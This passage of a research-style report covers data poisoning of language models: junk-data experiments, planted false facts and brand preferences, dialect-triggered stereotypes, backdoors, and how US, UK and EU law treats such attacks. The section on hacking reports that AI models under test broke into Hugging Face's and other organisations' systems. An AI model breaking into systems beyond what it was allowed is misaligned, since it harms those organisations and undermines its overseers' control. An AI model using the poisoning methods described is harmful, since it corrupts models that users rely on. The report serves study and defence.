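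Here K and M are constants. The first part is the information lost to the cap, and the second is the damage from poison. The best choice of τ makes the two parts equal, and their total is then 2√(KMε), so the exponent on ε is 0.5. When each parameter has plenty of clean examples, the same version gives an exponent of 1. Poison does more damage when a parameter has few clean examples, because there is little to correct the distortion from a single poisoned one.

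This is a plausible account of why small amounts of poison could do more harm than standard theory predicts. Whether it applies to real language models depends on several assumptions that the team has not tested. The team also warns that the power law may not hold at very low poison rates, so it would be an unreliable way to estimate the damage from, say, 250 documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

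A developer would also find it hard to notice a small drop in performance. Halder and colleagues could measure Δ because they had trained a clean counterpart of every poisoned model, which no company is likely to do for a large commercial model. A perplexity of 12.1 looks normal to someone who doesn't know it would have been 12 without the poison.

### Training on junk posts from X

Text can lower a model's ability even if nobody intended it to. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* with posts from X, formerly Twitter. People wrote the posts for other people to read, so the study tested toxic data rather than tampered data.

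The group took a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The engagement definition used only a post's length and popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the quality definition, the language model GPT-4o-mini labelled conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about glamorous lifestyles as junk, and accurate or thoughtful posts as the control. Each of the four datasets contained 1.22 million tokens.

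The researchers then took four post-trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained copies of each on either junk or control posts, using ordinary next-token prediction, and then trained the copies on 5,000 example answers. Under both definitions, the models trained on junk did worse at reasoning and at finding information in long texts than those trained on control posts. The effect size, Hedges' g, was above 0.3 in each case. Hedges' g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores among the models, corrected for small samples.

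For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the group also mixed junk and control posts in different proportions. These are the scores under the engagement definition, on scales from 0 to 100. The "no posts" model received only the example answers.

| Test | No posts | 0% junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | 80% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
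| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Complying with harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

The large drop in reasoning happened without any fault in the machine or the software. UT Austin Center for Autonomy's *UT Austin Researchers Identify “Brain Rot” Effect in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that a model's quality can decline with no change to its architecture or scale. The premise that tests show nothing wrong does not hold here, because the loss would be obvious in an ordinary test. The developer can therefore discard the model before anyone uses it.

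Most of the wrong answers to the science questions came when models skipped some or all of their reasoning. In 84 percent of its failures, the model trained on popular short posts did no reasoning before answering. It made more errors when asked to criticise and revise its own answers. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism instead, after six rounds the model skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. The junk may have mainly taught the model a habit of answering too quickly, but the result does not establish this because GPT-4o-mini also contributed reasoning and facts of its own.

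### Criticisms of the junk experiment

Xing and colleagues argue that their result goes beyond the familiar point that bad data makes bad models, because engagement does not measure quality. A popular post can be well written, and a long, ignored one can be worthless. They also tested the two parts of the engagement definition separately. Compared with the control, choosing posts by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, and choosing by length alone lowered it by 10. For long texts, length had the larger effect, with a drop of 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity. This is good evidence that popular posts have some effect of their own, but the group has not identified what about them causes the harm.

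The main comparison is between short and long posts, so a model trained on short ones may just learn to give short answers. Defining junk by quality avoids part of this problem but depends on someone's judgement. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica pointed out in *Researchers show that training on “junk data” can lead to LLM “brain rot”* (2025) that separating junk from good content is neither simple nor fully objective. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76 percent of the time.

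Training on the control posts also changed the models. It raised Llama 3's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the rise from junk posts, and lowered scores on the science questions by about five points. So some of the apparent brain rot comes from training a finished assistant on any posts from X. The personality scores rose and fell irregularly as the share of junk increased, so they are weaker evidence than the reasoning scores.

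The most important criticism of applying the experiment to ordinary web corpora is the amount of junk it used. With 20 percent junk under the engagement definition, Llama 3 scored less than one point below the control on the science questions. Under the quality definition, a model trained on 80 percent junk scored 77.6, slightly better than the control's 76.6, and only the model trained entirely on junk did clearly worse, at 67.7. Developers mix social media posts with many other kinds of text, usually before post-training. The experiment shows what a high concentration of junk can do to a finished model, which matters most for companies that keep updating their models on new posts.

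The researchers found the loss difficult to reverse. They took the model trained on popular short posts and trained it further on up to 50,000 example answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts, or, in separate runs, on clean web text. The example answers helped more, but the best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. The gap on the science questions had been 20 points, so the repair recovered less than 3. The group deliberately used general-purpose data rather than reasoning problems like those in the test. A developer who knew that the model had stopped reasoning before it answered could choose examples to correct that, and might do considerably better.

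## How poisoning differs from breaking into a computer

Intrusion, or conventional hacking, means gaining or using access to a computer system without permission. An intruder defeats a control meant to keep people out, such as a password check, whereas a poisoner places text in a source that the developer chose to read from. Either method may leave the developer with a model it cannot trust, but the law treats them differently.

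Suppose two people want a company's chatbot to say that the lighthouse at Orrin Bay is green. The first steals an engineer's password, logs in to the company's servers and adds the claim to the instructions that the chatbot receives with every question. The second writes the claim in comments on travel blogs and waits for the company's crawler to collect them. Only the first has used a computer that the company had closed to outsiders, since the blogs accept comments from anyone.

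| | Intrusion with a stolen password or software flaw | Poisoning through public web text |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker operates the victim's computer | The attacker never connects to the developer's computer |
| Permission | The owner forbids the access | The website accepts posts, and the developer chooses to collect them |
| What the attacker exploits | A careless user or a programming mistake | The developer's need for more text than anyone can check |
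| Timing | The effect can begin at once | The effect begins after a later training run |
| Certainty | The attacker can see whether the access works | Most attempts fail, and the attacker cannot see which |
| Choice of victim | A particular organisation | Any developer that collects the text |
| Traces | Logins, commands and changed files on the victim's computers | Text on a public page and a copy in the corpus |
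| Attribution | Investigators trace a connection | Investigators have to identify an author and a motive |
| Repair | Close the gap and restore a clean backup | Remove the text, then retrain or correct the model |

An intrusion can happen quickly. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the models found a flaw on July 9 in the software that linked their test environment to the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems two days later and took about 17,000 actions in under two days. By contrast, years can pass before a model is trained on poisoned text, and most planted comments never reach a corpus. An intruder can also see immediately whether a password works, whereas a poisoner has to wait for a new model and even then cannot tell which comments were in its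 training data.

A poisoner has little control over which company is affected, because many developers use the same Common Crawl archives. But by choosing a topic or a trigger, the poisoner has some control over which users are affected.

Poisoning and intrusion differ less in the traces they leave than the table suggests, because victims often miss intrusions too. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Cohen and colleagues report that two of them had not noticed. Evidence of poisoning may be on a public page, but the developer doesn't know which of several billion pages to check. The website may have the commenter's account details, but the developer does not. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues complained in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) that developers did not build machine-learning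 systems with forensics in mind, and recommended better logs and automatic alerts. For a model trained on web text, a useful log would record where each document came from, when the crawler collected it and when the model trained on it.

A poisoner does face some controls, such as a blog's spam filter and the filters used to curate training data, but these mostly check the text rather than the author's right to submit it. A well-written false page may meet a quality filter's standard for what looks worth keeping, whereas using a stolen password defeats the purpose of a password check, which is to control who may enter.

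### Borderline cases

The distinction becomes harder to apply when an attack involves more than one computer or more than one stage:

| Case | Poisoning? | Intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an expired domain that a dataset lists | Yes | No |
| Vandalising an encyclopedia just before a snapshot | Yes | No |
| Hacking a website to plant text for a crawler | Yes | Yes, into the website |
| An employee secretly altering a dataset | Yes | Only if the employee had no right to change the files |
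| A planted backdoor that later gives an outsider control of a machine | Yes | Yes, when the outsider uses it |

Anyone can gain control of an expired domain by buying it. Carlini and colleagues showed that this can also give the buyer control of part of a dataset. The attack fails if someone checks the downloaded files against hashes, but without that check the buyer has no security measure to bypass. Someone who took over a domain by stealing its owner's password would be hacking as well as poisoning data.

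Vandalising Wikipedia breaks the site's rules, but it isn't breaking in, because anyone can edit most of its articles. That might change if the site had told the vandal to stay away. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a defendant who kept sending automated messages to Facebook users after Facebook had ordered him to stop. The court found that he had broken the main American anti-hacking law. A banned vandal who returns to Wikipedia under a new name is in a similar position, although he would be intruding on Wikipedia's computers, not those of a company that trains on its text.

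An attacker who hacks a website to plant text harms both the website's owner and the model's developer. The attacker gets past the website's security, and the developer's crawler then collects the planted text in the usual way. The website's owner may find signs of a break-in, but the developer's computers will show none.

An employee who secretly alters a dataset is poisoning it, because the developer has not agreed to the change. If the employee's job includes editing that dataset, they have misused their access, which is a breach of trust rather than a break-in. If they got into files they weren't authorized to access, they have also broken in.

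Someone can use a backdoor planted by poisoning to break into a computer. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that a backdoor could let someone bypass a login, steal data or run hidden commands. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, for example, a poisoned agent learned to run a harmful command when its trigger appeared. The intrusion would begin when someone, not necessarily the person who planted the poison, used the trigger to operate a machine without permission. Planting the poison would not by itself have given the attacker access to anything.

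Intruders can also poison training data after they break in. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the non-profit MITRE, lists this as a way for intruders to keep their access. An intruder who expects to lose a stolen password might add training data that teaches the next model a backdoor.

Some model files in AI repositories contain ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads the model. OWASP treats this as a risk beyond data poisoning. The harm doesn't depend on the model learning anything from the code, so this is conventional hacking carried out through a model file.

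### Why security bodies class poisoning as an attack

Poisoning can be an attack without being an intrusion. Similarly, someone who sends a website so many requests that it stops responding has attacked it without breaking into it.

The standard American reference on the subject is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. It classifies attacks partly by what the attacker can control. In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training data, which the taxonomy lists separately from the ability to query a model, change the web pages it retrieves or change its parameters. Under this definition, an attacker can therefore poison data without accessing the developer's computers.

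The taxonomy also classifies attacks by their aim. It lists data poisoning under violating integrity, which means making a system produce output that suits the attacker, and under disrupting availability, which means preventing other people from getting timely and consistent use of the system. It also lists backdoor poisoning under attacks on privacy, a category that would cover the experiment in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models to repeat text from their context. OWASP simply calls data poisoning an integrity attack.

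MITRE's catalogue covers poisoning with and without a break-in. According to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain, or an attacker can add it after gaining access to the system. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes a method that needs no access, in which an attacker puts a poisoned dataset online for developers to adopt. The dataset can be new or an altered copy of an existing one.

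OWASP uses the term "data poisoning" more broadly than its strict definition allows. OWASP's examples include developers who train on unverified data and users who accidentally reveal private information, so a problem on its list may not involve an attacker. The broader use makes sense in a checklist for developers, who need to guard against accidents as well as attacks.

### The comparison with software supply chains

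Both NIST and MITRE connect poisoning with supply-chain attacks. Most programs include components written by other people. In a software supply-chain attack, someone adds malicious code to such a component, and the victim's own update process installs it. The attacker may never have accessed the victim's computers before then. Similarly, in poisoning, the developer's own crawler collects the attacker's text, and the developer's training program trains the model on it.

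The comparison is most accurate for datasets that developers obtain from a supplier. MITRE's *Data* notes that an attacker could target outside companies hired to label examples. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 newsletter *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill* reported that hackers had stolen and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. This was theft, not poisoning, but hackers who can copy a supplier's data may also be able to change it, and customers would then receive tampered data from a company they trust.

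The comparison with software supply-chain attacks is weaker for ordinary web pages. A software company can list its suppliers and check that each component is the version the supplier released. A developer who trains on Common Crawl has millions of suppliers and no contract with most of them. Vassilev and colleagues recommend hashes as a basic protection against hijacked domains, but a blog comment that was false from the start would still match its hash. Malicious code also follows its author's instructions when it runs, whereas poisoned text only shifts the probabilities of a model's outputs and may have no noticeable effect.

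### What American law covers

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. Some of its offences depend on unauthorised access, and one depends on unauthorised damage (govinfo, *Title 18*).

The broadest access offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and thereby obtains information. Poisoning through public web text does not fit this offence well. Someone who comments on a blog has permission to use the blog and never accesses the developer's computers. They also obtain no information from the developer, because the information goes from them to the developer.

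Courts used to disagree about whether people broke the CFAA by using their access for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled much of this in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police officer who took money to search a police database had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) summarises the test as whether a technological gate blocks the person from that part of the system. An employee with permission to edit a dataset would therefore probably not commit the access offence by poisoning it.

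Kilovaty argues that prompt injection can still be unauthorised access, because the user gets around restrictions the developer has built into the system. A prosecutor might say the same of text designed to get past a filter on training data. But Kilovaty's argument concerns people who use a chatbot directly to obtain forbidden content, and he acknowledges that courts may see some restrictions as a "speed bump" rather than a "real barrier". A filter that rates the quality of web pages seems even less like a real barrier.

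The damage offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A), fits poisoning better. A person commits it by knowingly sending a program, command or other information and thereby deliberately damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, which covers practically every computer on the internet. Unlike (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C), this offence does not require unauthorised access, so a person can commit it without breaking into a computer.

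The CFAA defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of a computer system or of the programs and data on it, so a system can be damaged without ceasing to work. The strongest objection to calling poisoning harmless is that a poisoned model has lost its integrity. If so, the model may be damaged in the legal sense even though it runs perfectly.

To convict the person who wrote about the green lighthouse, a prosecutor would have to prove each part of the offence:

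- **Transmission.** The author sent information to the blog. The developer's crawler then fetched it, so the defence could say that the author transmitted nothing to the developer.
- **Damage.** The model's answers about the lighthouse would have to count as an impairment of its integrity, although every large model contains errors.
- **Cause.** The comment would have to be responsible for the change, which is very difficult to show when other pages may contain the same claim.
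- **Intent.** The author must have meant to cause the damage. A joke or an honest mistake would not be enough.
- **Authorisation.** The developer must not have authorised the damage, even though it chose to collect the text.

Intent would be easiest to prove against people who announce it. Poison Fountain's stated aim is to damage "machine intelligence systems", which is close to the wording of the offence. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so a prosecutor could bring a case without proving that any model had learned from the text.

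A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, including losses of at least $5,000 in a year, interference with medical treatment, or damage to ten or more protected computers. Otherwise the maximum is usually one year. Losses include the reasonable cost of investigating the damage and restoring the system, so the cost of retraining even a small commercial model could exceed $5,000. If the harm is serious enough, the victim can also sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. A victim could therefore still sue over a backdoor that went unnoticed for more than two years.

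### Legal scholars on both sides

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, concluded that poisoning probably counts as the damage offence. They reasoned that the attacker knowingly sends "code" or "commands" to the system, which impairs its integrity or availability. They did not think tricking a finished model with a misleading input was the same offence, because the model gives a wrong answer but remains unimpaired. They also correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read the access offence narrowly, as it later did in *Van Buren*.

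Their main example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because users had taught it to write racist posts. Those users sent messages straight to Microsoft's system, which learned from them. The argument is weaker for scraped text, because someone who publishes a web page sends nothing to the developer.

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues were more cautious in their earlier paper. They described an experiment in which poisoned medical data changed the recommended drug dose by 359 percent for a tenth of patients, and wrote that such an attack "could plausibly" violate the CFAA. They were less sure about a system like Tay, which was supposed to learn from whatever people told it. Without a fixed standard for correct output, it is hard to say when an innocent message becomes malicious or when the system is damaged. The same difficulty arises with a general-purpose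 language model, though a false answer about a drug dose would be easier to call damage than an unusual opinion.

Calo and colleagues found good arguments both for and against treating poisoning as a violation of the CFAA. They imagined a lender that asks internet users for examples of risky and cautious behaviour, and uses them to train a model to judge who should get a loan. A group of teenagers submits thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all labelled as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers have planted a harmful rule in the model. They would clearly have violated the CFAA if they had broken into the system to write the same rule by hand, but they planted it by doing exactly what the lender invited people to do.

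Court cases support both arguments. In one group, courts applied the CFAA to people who flooded an organisation with emails or phone calls. Publishing an email address lets anyone write to it but does not authorise them to make it unusable. The same reasoning could apply to a developer who collects public text.

The other argument relies on *United States v. Kane*, an unpublished case about a man who found that pressing a certain series of buttons made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but did not apply the CFAA to him, because he had not bypassed any security measure. Calo and colleagues suggest that the lender might be in the same position as the machine's designer.

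The email cases seem a better guide to the damage offence than *Kane*, because the court in *Kane* considered whether the player had circumvented a control, and the damage offence does not require circumvention. They are still an imperfect match, because a flood of email disrupts a system as it arrives, while poisoned text has no effect until the developer selects it and trains on it. A person who secretly planted a backdoor would have a much weaker defence than someone who posted nonsense on their own website, but the outcome is uncertain in both cases.

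A broad interpretation would also cause problems. Calo and colleagues compare someone who defaces a stop sign to fool a driverless car with someone who wears make-up to fool a facial recognition camera. Both deliberately mislead a machine, but only the person wearing make-up has a right to alter the thing the machine sees. Similarly, someone who fills their own website with nonsense has a better claim to be left alone than someone who plants it on other people's pages. Much of this text is also speech. Kilovaty accepts that some manipulation of AI may be protected speech or legitimate security research, but the CFAA has no exception for research.

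*Data Leverage* (2020) presents poisoning as a way for the public to pressure technology companies, but notes that the CFAA may apply in some cases. If a company finds and deletes the poisoned data, the protest has the same effect as a data strike, in which people withhold their data. Withholding data is not normally a computer crime, so the legal risk of the protest could depend on how well the company's filters work.

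*Zero Day Delivery Hacking Risks and the Use of Machine Learning* (2024), which examines military logistics, argues that existing law does not deal adequately with attacks on machine learning and that Congress should amend the CFAA.

No prosecution or lawsuit over poisoned web text appears to have tested these arguments by late 2026. In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues, who were writing about models that break into other computers, noted that no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models. An executive order signed in June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers. In a poisoning case the AI would be the target, so the order gives little indication of whether prosecutors would pursue one.

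### The British and European rules

British law also has an offence that does not require breaking in. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, either intending to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data, or being reckless as to whether the act will do so. "Reliability" describes the harm from poisoning more naturally than most legal terms. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the model actually became less reliable. The intention need not concern any particular computer, which matters because a poisoner rarely knows who will collect the text.

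The difficult question is whether the act was unauthorised. Under section 17 of the Act, an act is unauthorised if the person is not responsible for the computer and does not have consent from someone who is. The owner of a blog that accepts comments consents to receiving them, and a developer that crawls the blog arguably does too. But consent can have limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer, the High Court held that a company which accepts email does not thereby consent to email sent to disrupt its system. A British court might reason in the same way about text written to corrupt a model, though it would first have to decide whether posting on someone else's website is an act "in relation to" the developer's computer.

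The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers rather than on attackers. Article 15, which names data poisoning, covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or assess credit, and requires measures against manipulation of the training data "where appropriate". Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* overstates this when it says that the Act requires companies to defend against poisoning. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to maintain adequate cybersecurity, but that clause does not mention poisoning by name. Neither clause makes it a crime to poison a model.

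This approach addresses Calo and colleagues' concern that, under American law, companies may feel less obliged to protect their systems against poisoning if it does not count as hacking. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases against companies with poor security. Calo and colleagues suggested that it could treat weak protection against known attacks on machine learning as a separate unfair practice. A regulator could then hold a developer responsible for ignoring an obvious risk without deciding whether the person who wrote the text was a hacker.

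## False information learned from poisoned text

An attacker can teach a model false information by repeating it often enough in the text the model is trained on. The attack needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

### How repetition changes an answer

Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The lighthouse at Orrin Bay is". A share q of them end in "green" and the rest end in "white". If a model gives "green" the probability p, its average penalty on these endings is:

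−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q, so a model trained only on these sentences would end up giving "green" a probability equal to its share of them. The size of the whole corpus does not appear in the formula. If 30 honest pages mention the lighthouse's colour, an attacker needs only 31 to outnumber them. Someone who wanted a model to name the wrong capital of France would have to outnumber a vast number of correct pages. Obscure subjects are therefore much easier targets.

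Real models follow this rule only loosely, because they also learn from related text and rarely train on any one claim for long enough to settle at q. Researchers often measure how far a model has moved by comparing two log probabilities:

m = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

In the toy example from the first section, three training steps on the false sentence moved m from 1.8 to −0.2. "White" was still almost as probable as "green", so a chatbot that picks answers according to these probabilities would often say "white". Papers on the subject call a model's preference for one answer over another a "belief", which here means only the sign and size of m.

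### Learned errors and invented facts

Language models also produce falsehoods that were not in their training text, which researchers call hallucination. A model trained on no text about Orrin Bay still assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a user asks what color the lighthouse there is, the model may answer "red" because many lighthouses are red, and "white" when the user asks again.

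A model that has learned a planted claim should give the same wrong answer each time, even when the question is worded differently. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) attributes hallucinations to unstable or low-confidence output, whereas poisoning promotes one false fact until it displaces the true one. Asking a question many times is therefore a useful first check, but it can't prove poisoning, because some models invent the same thing repeatedly and an honest mistake that is common on the web also produces a consistent error.

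### The brand-preference experiment

Graf and colleagues tested whether text like the comments in their inclusion study could give a model a preference between competing companies. They used three pairs of competitors, Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort, using 40 as poison and keeping 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3 with varying amounts of poison, then post-trained each model on clean example answers.

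To score a model, the researchers took each test answer and made a copy with the two company names swapped. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice, so a model with no preference would score about 50 percent. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over the three pairs:

| Poison rate | Score before post-training | Score after post-training |
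|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the preference rose by 19 points during pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after post-training. The three pairs had 60 test questions in total, so 2.6 points corresponds to one or two questions. The clean models' scores varied by more than that between model sizes. Post-training seems to have removed almost all of the measurable preference from the largest model, although the smallest one kept 7.4 points.

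Before post-training, the effect depended more on the amount of poison than on its share. Graf's group trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives these approximate amounts:

| Model size | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
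| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 points |

One model was eleven times the size of the other, but their preferences shifted by similar amounts when they trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens. This resembles the fixed-count result for backdoors, though the paper does not present it that way. The effect levelled off at around 20 points. The poison for each pair consisted of 40 texts repeated many times, and further repetition apparently did little to extend the preference to new questions.

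The poison's format also affected the results. Most of the figures come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. The researchers also tried plain questions and answers without labels, which look more like real comments. These raised the largest model's score by 18.2 points before post-training, but after post-training the model scored 0.3 points below the clean model.

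### What the score leaves out

The score compares two sentences that the researchers supplied and doesn't measure how likely the model is to write either one. A model asked which car to buy might list the strengths of both brands or name a third, whatever its score. The score also counts a slight preference for one sentence the same as a strong one. A rise from 52.5 to 71.5 percent therefore doesn't mean that an additional 19 percent of users would receive a recommendation for Citroën.

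The test could also miss real effects, because a model might mention the favoured brand first or describe it more warmly without giving it a higher probability in the test sentences. The experiment shows that planted comments can move a model's probabilities and that ordinary post-training can move them most of the way back. To learn what users would notice, someone would have to read the models' answers.

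In a 2024 pretraining study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a preference that survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The near-disappearance in Graf's largest model may therefore not occur in other models.

### Medical misinformation

The best-known study of planted falsehoods in a specialist field is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025). They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open corpus, by replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the clean version.

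The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models, probably in part because the poison was selective. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre, describes it as aimed at particular medical topics, and a broad exam may contain few questions on any one of them. This also helps to explain why poisoning only one token in 100,000 had an effect, since those tokens could be a large part of what the corpus contains about one treatment.

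Alber's group proposed checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links, such as a link between a drug and the disease it treats. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and looks for matching links. The check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. F1 combines recall R, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with precision P, the share of its warnings that are correct:

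F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80 percent, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. The method does not depend on what caused the model's error, so it could also catch hallucinations. But it can only check the kinds of claims that the database covers.

A clinical review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), cites the study as a reason not to treat benchmark scores as the main sign of safety. It also argues that for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, hidden instructions in the text they read are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. This seems right for a hospital choosing a tool today, since nobody has shown that a medical model in use was trained on planted misinformation.

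### Overwriting facts a model already knows

Developers sometimes update a finished model by pretraining it further on newer text. Churina and colleagues tested whether this could replace facts the model had already learned. They used four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and simple facts such as which animal runs fastest. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, in this case "tiger" instead of "cheetah". They wrote both versions in the style of news stories, encyclopedia articles, forum posts, social media posts and academic papers.

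They trained the models on a corpus that contained nothing except statements about 52 of these items, and varied the share of false ones. This share was 10 percent at its lowest, so it is not comparable with a poison rate in a web corpus. It is closer to q, the share of false statements about one subject:

| False statements in the training text | Model gives the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
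| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, 50 to 100 percent poison changed over 55 percent of answers, but the detailed results show this only at 90 and 100 percent. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models still gave the false answer less than a third of the time. Their earlier training presumably protected them, as it might for well-known facts in general. It would not help with events that happened after that training, since the models would have no earlier knowledge of them.

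As the share of false text rose, the models gave fewer correct answers and more planted ones, while the proportion of unclear answers stayed at about 25 to 35 percent. Because poisoning did not make the models noticeably more hesitant, a user who treats vague answers as a warning sign would not be alerted to the errors.

The model's preference often seemed stable for a long time, then changed suddenly. The measure may explain some of this suddenness, because even if m declines gradually, the label changes from "correct" to "poisoned" only when m crosses zero. When all the statements were false, the preference visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. The researchers say this was roughly 100,000 tokens, though the batch size they list would allow up to a million.

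The researchers also asked poisoned models to justify the false answers. Early in training, the models gave coherent but false reasons, for example that helium has four protons, when it has two. Later the models kept the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition and fragments. When they were asked in Russian about facts poisoned in English, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of the errors were unclear answers rather than the planted ones.

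Tests by Churina and colleagues only partly support their claim that the poisoning replaces facts without a broad loss of ability. Scores for truthfulness and for preferring helpful and harmless answers were mostly stable, but scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell severely. Further training on the correct statements caused only a small drop, so the false statements probably caused the larger one. Oddly, the 7-billion-parameter model got better at formal logic. A web corpus would surround the false claims with billions of unrelated tokens, which might prevent much of the damage to other abilities but might also make the model learn the false claims less strongly.

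### Planting stereotypes through dialect

Poisoned text can also teach a model harmful false beliefs about people. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned models on ordinary examples mixed with a few poisoned ones. The poisoned examples paired questions in African American Vernacular English with answers expressing racist stereotypes. The dialect therefore worked as a trigger that people would set off just by writing as they normally do.

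The group then asked the models questions in the dialect and in Standard American English, and used an automatic tool to score the answers for toxicity. These are the scores for questions in the dialect, with higher numbers for more toxic answers:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
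| 40 | 3,960 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 200 | About 4,000 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 2.4 |

In the table, the larger model scored higher in two of the five poisoned runs and lower in three, which does not support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more susceptible. Adding clean examples to 200 poisoned ones made the smaller model far more toxic and the larger one far less. Scores for Standard American English usually rose less, though the smaller model reached 11.5 in one run.

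The toxicity tool missed much of the harm. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, flagged stereotypes in many politely worded answers, such as portrayals of the speaker as lazy or criminal. It flagged stereotypes in 72 percent of the larger model's answers when 200 of about 4,000 training examples were poisoned. A developer who tests only in standard English, or only for rude words, could release a model that treats some users worse than others. However, the experiment poisoned fine-tuning data, which few outsiders can reach, and doesn't show that scattered web comments would have the same effect.

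### The Pravda network

Researchers planted all these falsehoods in their own models. The best-known suspected real-world attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says the network covers 49 countries with about 150 domains. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024. (Both organizations' figures appear in NewsGuard text that the AI Incident Database reposted.) Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites mostly copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

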